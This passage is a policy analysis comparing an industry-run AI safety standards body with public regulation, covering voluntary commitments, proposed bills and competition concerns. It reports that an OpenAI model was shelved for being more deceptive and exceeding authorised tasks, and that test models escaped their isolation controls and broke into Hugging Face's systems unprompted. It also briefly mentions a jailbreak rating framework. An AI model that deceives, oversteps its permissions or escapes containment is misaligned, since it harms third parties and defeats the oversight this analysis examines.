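Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's public call, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No news outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December.

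Li describes four planned jobs for SAFA. It would support third-party testing before a developer releases a model, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The last job may be the most useful, because many of those promises are too vague to check.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI already does some testing, but part of the group doubted it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests. Some members wanted to add more tests to CAISI's.

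Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, though it might include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold itself, so three companies would decide when their rivals had to submit to evaluation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Meta's absence would also be a problem for safety. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against a standards body, so Meta may not volunteer.

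The companies have not said how SAFA would enforce anything, as Stan notes. Unlike a broker that FINRA expels, an AI company that left SAFA could keep selling its models, though its reputation might suffer somewhat. Large customers could also insist on SAFA's approval before buying a model, which would give SAFA some real influence over companies that sell mainly to businesses, but much less over a developer that gives its model away.

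With no supervisor above SAFA, a lot would depend on who ran it. The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (金融界), in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Others discussed for the leadership included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. As scientific advisers, the group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. It had not yet contacted everyone under consideration. Barnes or Christiano would bring technical credibility, but an adviser can't make a company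 delay a model unless SAFA's rules allow it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

The three companies already belong to an industry safety body. They founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing safety science, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. Its board has one employee from each of the six companies, mostly from policy departments.

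The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Its entire 2025 revenue would pay for three very good AI engineers, at Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year each. SAFA would need far more money if it decided to test models itself.

The Forum has been fairly productive for its size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026, on subjects from biological risk thresholds to the security of AI agents. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that AI companies and philanthropists pay for. One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

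In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have since exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to take part. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much members have held back.

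Some of this work could go straight into SAFA's rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three tasks that people often treat as one, and warns that a scheme that confuses them may collect too much to act on or too little for meaningful oversight. The Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. Ratings depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to discover and to use. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

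None of the Forum's three tasks includes checking whether members follow its advice. SAFA's planners want a body with more power to carry out its decisions and possibly a role in testing. The Forum's record shows that fierce competitors can work together on technical questions and exchange sensitive information. It is little evidence of whether they would penalise one another, since the Forum was never meant to impose penalties. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the underlying problem.

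### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having internal and external testers attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which someone could steal and run), and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point if its documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled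 the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. SAFA's three founders had the three best scores, which is a point in their favour, but none of the 16 companies showed that it had kept every promise.

Scores varied widely between promises. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored more than two thirds.) Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements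 that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Information sharing has since improved, as more developers have signed testing agreements with CAISI.

These scores measure public evidence, so they are probably lower than the companies' actual compliance. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. However, Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company was also acting against the promise. They also couldn't tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments or was already doing what it promised. The White House had no system for monitoring the results, so outside researchers could assess only what companies chose to reveal.

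Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but the gap would probably exist without it. The Forum admits only firms that already have a record of safety work, and its members are among the richest companies in the industry, with large staffs to write reports. Several of the other companies mostly don't develop frontier models, so some of the promises hardly applied to them.

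### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The companies' promises in Seoul were more specific. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". They agreed to publish safety frameworks setting all this out.

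By February 2025, most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise, according to The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies. After four more companies joined, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that the companies with nothing comparable included Mistral, Inflection and three Chinese developers. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight of the 20 had therefore not kept the promise that was easiest to check, and they faced no formal penalty.

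Publishing a framework accomplishes little if the framework is weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

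This is a demanding standard for a young industry, as the researchers acknowledge, and it measures what companies put in writing, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework requires. The wording also leaves companies a lot of discretion, which is more damaging to the case for voluntary promises. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who has the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Some frameworks had also weakened over time without a clear explanation.

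Even so, the study contains one of the better arguments for SAFA. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. SAFA could therefore achieve a large improvement by persuading each member to do what at least one competitor had already promised. The improvement would be largest in governance, for example in giving a senior executive responsibility for risk.

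The same study also notes that several companies judge the risk of their own models partly by comparison with what competitors have released. If every company does this, one company's lower standard can give others an excuse to lower theirs. A common standard would stop this only if members had to meet it regardless of what non-members did.

Some of these promises are becoming legally enforceable. California's S.B. 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear, and vague wording makes one harder to prove. A company worried about fines might prefer to keep its framework vague. SAFA's plan to spell out past promises is therefore more valuable than it would have been two years ago, because clearer promises would be easier for California to enforce. The prospect of enforcement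 may also make companies more cautious about what they let SAFA write down.

### Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's unreleased model

In 2026 the two companies that scored best on the White House commitments each had to choose between a safety rule and a competitive advantage. Anthropic changed its rule, while OpenAI followed its own and gave up a planned release.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It originally committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors were doing. It lists what Anthropic will do alone separately from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the industry list is more demanding. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety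 work, but called the roadmap's targets goals rather than firm commitments.

Anthropic was open about the change and gave its reasons, and it may have been right that stopping alone would have achieved little. But people who had relied on the original promise, including employees and policymakers, had no way to hold the company to it. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it became hard to keep, which was when it was supposed to matter most. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control, although each company sets its own thresholds under that promise. S.B. 53 doesn't prevent a company from rewriting its framework.

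SAFA's supporters could reasonably cite this as evidence for their side, since Anthropic's complaint was about acting alone. An agreement with Google and OpenAI would remove much of the pressure, but Meta, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers could still move ahead.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which no law required, is the best recent evidence that a company can keep an inconvenient rule voluntarily. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

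It is difficult to tell how much restraint this took without knowing how badly the model failed. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interests may have supported the same decision as its safety rules. OpenAI probably lost little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

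OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. If it had quietly lowered the pass mark, outsiders would probably not have found out. SAFA could improve on this by fixing the pass mark in advance and having a qualified third party run the tests. A company could still release a model that failed, but the release would be harder to explain if the result were public. SAFA's founders have not said whether they would publish results.

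### The critics and the companies' answer

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam the former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised leaving regulation to the labs, as Stan reported. Clegg's criticism carries some extra weight because he used to help run Meta. The evidence on past promises largely supports both men. Companies have kept many of their promises, especially the easy ones, but outsiders have often been unable to check the rest, and signatories that did nothing have faced few consequences.

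The companies reply, in effect, that they want government standards as well. According to Stan, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company would slow down, and asked for national and international standards for frontier AI. OpenAI also wants the US government to lead on worldwide rules for AI systems that improve themselves. On this view, Gates is attacking a position that SAFA's founders don't hold, since they sought federal oversight first and would still accept it.

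That is a fair reply to the charge that the companies want to escape regulation altogether. It doesn't explain what would protect the public if government oversight never came, and the September plan gives SAFA no legal power in the meantime. The founders could make their answer more convincing by committing now to publish test results, give outsiders a majority on the board, and support a law making SAFA's standards compulsory by a fixed date. They have not publicly made any of these commitments.

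## The case for a public regulator with its own powers

Advocates of a public regulator want a government agency to write the safety rules for frontier AI and to be able to stop releases. Several of the companies it would regulate agree, at least in part. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed an agency that could block models from its first day, and OpenAI has asked for compulsory government testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also backed compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, five months after the company's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's industry-run body.

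### Why the power should be public

An SRO's rules would affect people who have no say in choosing its board. Voters can at least remove the president and the members of Congress who control an agency. OpenAI writes in its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". In *Fear Itself* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, rejects self-regulation and wants workers and civil society to have a place in the decisions too.

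Polls suggest that most Americans want the government involved. Eighty percent of US adults think it should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to Lawfare. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from October 2026, reports that 64 percent think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. These figures count against leaving the matter to companies, but they don't help much in choosing between an agency and a supervised SRO. The Lawfare article that cites the 80 percent figure recommends an SRO.

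A government also knows things that companies don't. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers on which to run sensitive tests. An evaluator who has seen intelligence about a particular terrorist group can test whether a model would supply the step that the group is missing, while a private tester without a clearance would have to guess which step that is.

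A public regulator can bind firms that would rather not take part. This is a large advantage over SAFA, which Meta could ignore, and a smaller one over a supervised SRO, since Congress could make membership compulsory. Even then, an agency with its own enforcement powers could go straight to court when someone defies a penalty, while FINRA has to rely on the SEC.

Finally, an agency is supposed to protect people who have no connection with the industry. The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows why they might need protecting. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An SRO's members would pay for it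 and elect some of its governors, whereas an agency would have a legal duty to the victim as well as to the developer.

The same incident shows a weakness in many proposals for public regulation. The damage happened during internal testing, before a regulator could have used a power to stop releases.

### Amodei's aviation model

In June, Anthropic published a policy framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology summarises the framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the OpenAI blueprint of the same name. In Khan's account, the government would test models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* adds that Amodei wants the blocking power from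 the start, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews.

The comparison with aviation is mainly about the burden of proof. A manufacturer must satisfy the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under most of the voluntary AI arrangements in 2026, a developer could release a model while doubts about its safety remained unresolved.

The power to reverse a deployment matters because people often discover what a model can do only after its release. It would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but do much less about an open-weight model, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

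Aviation regulators can also draw on long experience of how aircraft fail. AI evaluators are still working out what to measure, so an agency that could block models immediately would sometimes have to rely on poor tests. Amodei's supporters reasonably answer that the government was already blocking models without agreed tests. In June it used export controls against Anthropic within days of promising a voluntary system. An agency with published criteria would at least have to explain its decisions.

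Anthropic does not seem to regard Hassabis's plan as a threat to its own. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the plan "excellent", according to Axios. Both proposals call for outside testing, and they differ mostly over who makes the final decision and how soon it becomes binding.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI would build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, but would not give it the power to stop a release. Under its proposal, Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it more money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to be evaluated there before public release.

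If CAISI examined a new model and found that its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks were easy to defeat, it would recommend a fix. The developer could decline and release the model anyway, provided it published the findings and its response. The developer could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even if CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or equipment.

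Khan argues that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. Congress could weaken the system without repealing anything, by underfunding the agency and letting the deadlines pass. OpenAI's plan is therefore a weak version of public regulation, in which the government would do the testing but the company would still make the decision.

The blueprint would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and secure their unreleased models against theft. CAISI-certified assessors would periodically review the most capable models, including those used only internally. They would look especially at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Because these reviews would not depend on a release, they might have uncovered problems like the ones behind the Hugging Face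 incident.

Khan objects that much of this depends on methods that nobody has developed yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. Agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report.

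OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws that cover the same frontier risks. Congress could replace them in a day, but building the evaluations might take years. California's S.B. 53 is already in force, so Khan warns of a period when the state rules are gone and the federal ones don't yet work. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in force until CAISI had begun testing, though companies would then have to wait for the single national rulebook they want.

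Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to create a market of private assessors. With only about five frontier developers to assess, government assessors might be quicker and more independent. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise, which would reduce the harm from one bad evaluator but would also give developers more chance to choose a lenient one.

### What financial regulation teaches

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026), Graham Steele argues that SROs can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Steele, who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions from 2021 to 2024 (Roosevelt Institute, *Graham Steele*), worries that a rushed response to alarming news about AI could entrench a few leading companies and their investors at the public's expense.

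A serious AI accident might resemble a financial crisis more than a dispute between a broker and a client. In a financial crisis, people lose jobs and homes even if they never dealt with the banks that failed. A regulator that mainly checks whether firms treat their customers properly could miss that kind of danger.

William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026), he recalls that two senators pressed Franklin Roosevelt to nationalise the banking system during the Depression. Roosevelt instead supported the 1934 law that relied on self-regulation. Gruver credits that approach with helping American capital markets outperform Europe's, and thinks federal control of AI would give China the lead.

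Gruver is right that Roosevelt left much of the daily work to industry, but nationalisation is a poor description of what Amodei or Steele wants. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also created the SEC, a public regulator with its own powers. Gruver also argues that customers would avoid AI products from companies outside a self-regulatory organisation, just as investors avoid brokers outside FINRA. But the law requires brokers to be in FINRA's system, so investors' behaviour is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a voluntary body.

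Steele fears that self-regulation will benefit the largest companies, while Gruver suspects that leading AI companies support government regulation because it would protect them from new entrants. Both could be right, since a start-up has to pay for expensive tests whether industry or government runs them.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, borrows from how the US government handles nuclear material and dangerous germs. It starts with a scale of hazard levels, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would have its own list of safeguards, with stronger protection for more dangerous models.

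The Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. The proposed AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months, which is ambitious because there is little agreement on how to measure these risks. Users can also make a model more dangerous after its release by giving it new tools, whereas a germ stays roughly as dangerous as it was when scientists classified it.

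The second part of the framework would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Large banks and nuclear power plants already have such teams, and Pentagon staff oversee work inside weapons factories. The AI examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was still under development. They would cover only national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

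On-site examiners are a better answer to the Hugging Face incident than a test shortly before release. An examiner could have asked, before the test began, what would happen if the models got past their isolation controls. But the framework includes no procedure for settling disputes between examiners and companies, and no explicit power to block a release. Examiners who work beside the same engineers every day may also become reluctant to challenge them.

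The third part applies only to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Pentagon spending on this work was nearly $200 million in 2025, according to the framework. Suppliers would have to disclose known risks and submit to independent testing. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability and penalties. A company that did the same with a consumer product would not face these penalties, even though members of the public might be harmed.

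### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress drafted several AI bills in 2026. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June, would rely on licensed private auditors to judge both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it, which is more than Google's proposed audits would do at first. In July, Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

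Senators from both parties were close to introducing a bill by September, as Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). They were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

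In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation to address catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include compulsory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

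By 4 December there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their rules.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill from Rep. Lori Trahan | Bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
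| Who tests | Evaluations under the new Commerce regulator | Evaluations under the new Commerce regulator | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block | The government | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | The government |
| What a developer risks | A block on the model | No release without approval | A block, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
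| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval comes before release | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to Amodei's aviation model. Developers would have to wait for approval, so a slow agency would delay releases. Under OpenAI's blueprint, releases would go ahead by default, so a slow agency would let untested models through. Both defaults carry risks, but a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release.

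The FRONTIER Act includes a power to block models but sets no binding safety standards. That would give officials flexibility while the science is immature. It could also leave developers unsure how to avoid a block and make it hard for courts to decide whether officials had acted fairly.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of several listed parts, such as helping to develop or release a biological weapon. The definition would not cover a model that helped thousands of criminals commit small frauds, even if the losses added up to billions. It could cover a near miss, because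 it requires only the risk of a disaster.

Liability under the SAFE AI Act would fit the Hugging Face case closely, since OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without being instructed to. It could also encourage developers to take care in areas that no evaluator checks. It is less useful for the worst outcomes, because a developer might be unable to pay for the damage and no payment could undo it.

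### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as the July FRONTIER Act (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, for reasons detailed in The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

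Evaluators would not need a licence, so a developer might be able to hire an unqualified or friendly one. The bill would also override some state laws. Most importantly, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would probably have to prove this using immature tests, while the developer held much of the evidence.

The court requirement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison to the FAA. An aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to show that a model was about to cause a catastrophe. Involving a judge has some merit, especially after the improvised restrictions in June. A bill could keep that protection by letting developers appeal after a block, without requiring the government to win in court first.

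Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". A revised draft could answer that criticism quite easily. The higher bar for blocking a model looks more like a deliberate choice than imprecise wording.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that an agency could pay enough to attract good engineers. OpenAI proposes copying the hiring rules of CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Those rules allowed faster recruitment and competitive pay. Experienced researchers could also serve temporary terms in government. The CHIPS rules weaken Thomas's claim that Congress doesn't make such exceptions for agencies, though pay under them may still fall well short of Thomas's estimate for a very good engineer.

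Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting these risks or to judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Khan partly agrees, since developers hold the models, the best methods and most of the talent. Even the government's classified knowledge would be hard to use, because agencies lack workable arrangements for sharing it with evaluators.

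But a government could acquire these things, as Khan points out. Microsoft suggests that officials build on industry's existing standards and bring in its expertise from the start, while keeping authority over the requirements. This seems enough to answer the claim that only an industry body could understand the technology, since an agency can take advice from engineers without giving their employers votes.

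Political control is a more serious objection. A president who disliked a company could press the agency to hold up its models or favour a rival's. Voters can't hold officials to account for rules they can't read, yet the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in the summer and did not publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

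Supporters can reply that an SRO's supervisor would be open to the same pressure, and that the June restrictions on Anthropic needed no new agency. Congress could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to the courts. Those protections would make abuse harder to commit and easier to spot, but they wouldn't eliminate it, because a company might lose months of sales before winning its appeal.

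The remaining objection is that legislation takes too long. IAPP thought a federal AI safety law was unlikely to pass before the November elections, and none did. But Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

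Slow legislation is a good reason to start SAFA in the meantime, but a weak reason to prefer a supervised SRO to a public regulator, because the SRO would also need a statute before it could compel anyone. Even if the president signed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, because they would take effect 18 months after signing.

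## The case against a single gatekeeper

Amodei and Hassabis disagree about whether government or industry should test frontier models, but under both plans a single body would eventually decide whether a company could release a model. Others object to such a body whoever runs it. They include a smaller AI developer, the leading maker of AI chips, Meta, companies that give their models away and a libertarian think tank. They don't agree on what should happen instead.

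### Gomez's cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, set out the smaller developer's objection in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a post of 13 September 2026. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and thinks the cost of hacking is falling faster than defences are improving, but he objects to who would write the rules. In his view, the leading American labs want an exemption from competition law so that they can set everyone's safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances, an arrangement he calls "a cartel by any other name".

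Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it recognised three rating agencies, but it never published criteria that would let a fourth qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to securities backed by subprime mortgages. Nguyen and colleagues use the same agencies to warn about who pays an evaluator, but Gomez is more concerned with the barrier that kept other evaluators out. The second precedent is from Europe in 1985, when car makers lobbied for an antitrust waiver, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

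A cartel normally restricts what its members produce, as a coordinated slowdown would. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that subscribers have brought an antitrust suit against four AI companies. But a slowdown among the leaders might help Cohere by giving it time to catch up. Gomez's precedents illustrate a different danger, that established firms will use safety as a reason to keep competitors out. That would hurt Cohere even without a slowdown.

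Cohere has its own interests here. It was worth about $20 billion after its deal with the German company Aleph Alpha (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*), and it appeals to customers who don't want to depend on American labs. Its safety framework also scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so the company might find a demanding standard harder to meet. None of this makes Gomez wrong about barriers to entry. He doesn't seem to oppose common standards as such, since in June he said G7 leaders and AI executives largely agreed on coordinating them.

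### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Safety testing could have this effect because much of the expense is the same however many customers a developer has.

Suppose testing costs every developer $10 million a year. Half would pay for five engineers, at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each, and the rest would pay for computing power and outside auditors. A developer with $30 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03 percent of it on testing. A developer with $150 million in revenue would spend 6.7 percent, a share 200 times as large.

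The second revenue figure is roughly what Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* estimates for Cohere in October 2025. Sacra puts Cohere's gross margin at 70 to 80 percent, so the bill would take 8 to 10 percent of the gross profit from which the company also has to pay for research.

The large developer might even come out ahead. If ten small competitors with $150 million each in sales raised their prices to cover the testing and lost 2 percent of those sales to the large developer, it would gain $30 million in sales. At a 70 percent margin, that is $21 million in gross profit for an outlay of $10 million.

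This could happen without anyone intending it, and just as easily if a public agency ran the tests. A test that prevents a serious accident may also be worth the damage to competition, so the arithmetic can't show that a safety rule is a pretext. But the arithmetic does give large developers a reason to accept a more expensive test than safety requires, which is a bigger problem if they help design the test.

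Charging companies by size would reduce the gap. FINRA already bases some of its fees on members' revenue. If an AI body did the testing itself and charged 0.1 percent of revenue, the small developer would pay $150,000 and the large one $30 million. The small developer would still need its own engineers to prepare the model and fix any problems the testers found.

### Would smaller developers have to comply?

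Supporters of a standards body can reply that companies like Cohere wouldn't have to pay for any of this. According to The Information, the stalled executive order covered makers of state-of-the-art models. Thomas and Google would start with a high computing threshold, and SAFA's first round would probably leave out even Meta. Cohere would probably be exempt under all these plans, and it would gain a small advantage if only its largest competitors had to pay for testing.

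That is a good answer for the first few years, but it may not last. Once a capability test replaced the computing threshold, as Thomas and Google intend, smaller companies would reach any fixed threshold as training became cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a startup can already come close to the leaders. The body could raise the threshold as the best models improved, so that it covered only the leaders. But then a developer could release a model without testing when an equally dangerous one had needed it a year earlier.

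An exempt company could also lose business. Gomez says that banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries use Cohere's systems. Cautious customers like these might start to require the body's approval, which a developer below the threshold might have no way to get. The body could largely solve this by offering smaller companies subsidised voluntary tests.

Thomas's attestation rule for businesses that deploy open-weight models would also apply to companies well below any threshold. Attesting is probably much cheaper than a full evaluation, but many more firms would have to do it.

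"Cartel" is therefore too strong a word for what the current plans would do to smaller developers. Gomez's rating-agency example is still a useful warning about SAFA, which would choose its own threshold and has not yet published criteria for who can join.

### Huang and Zuckerberg

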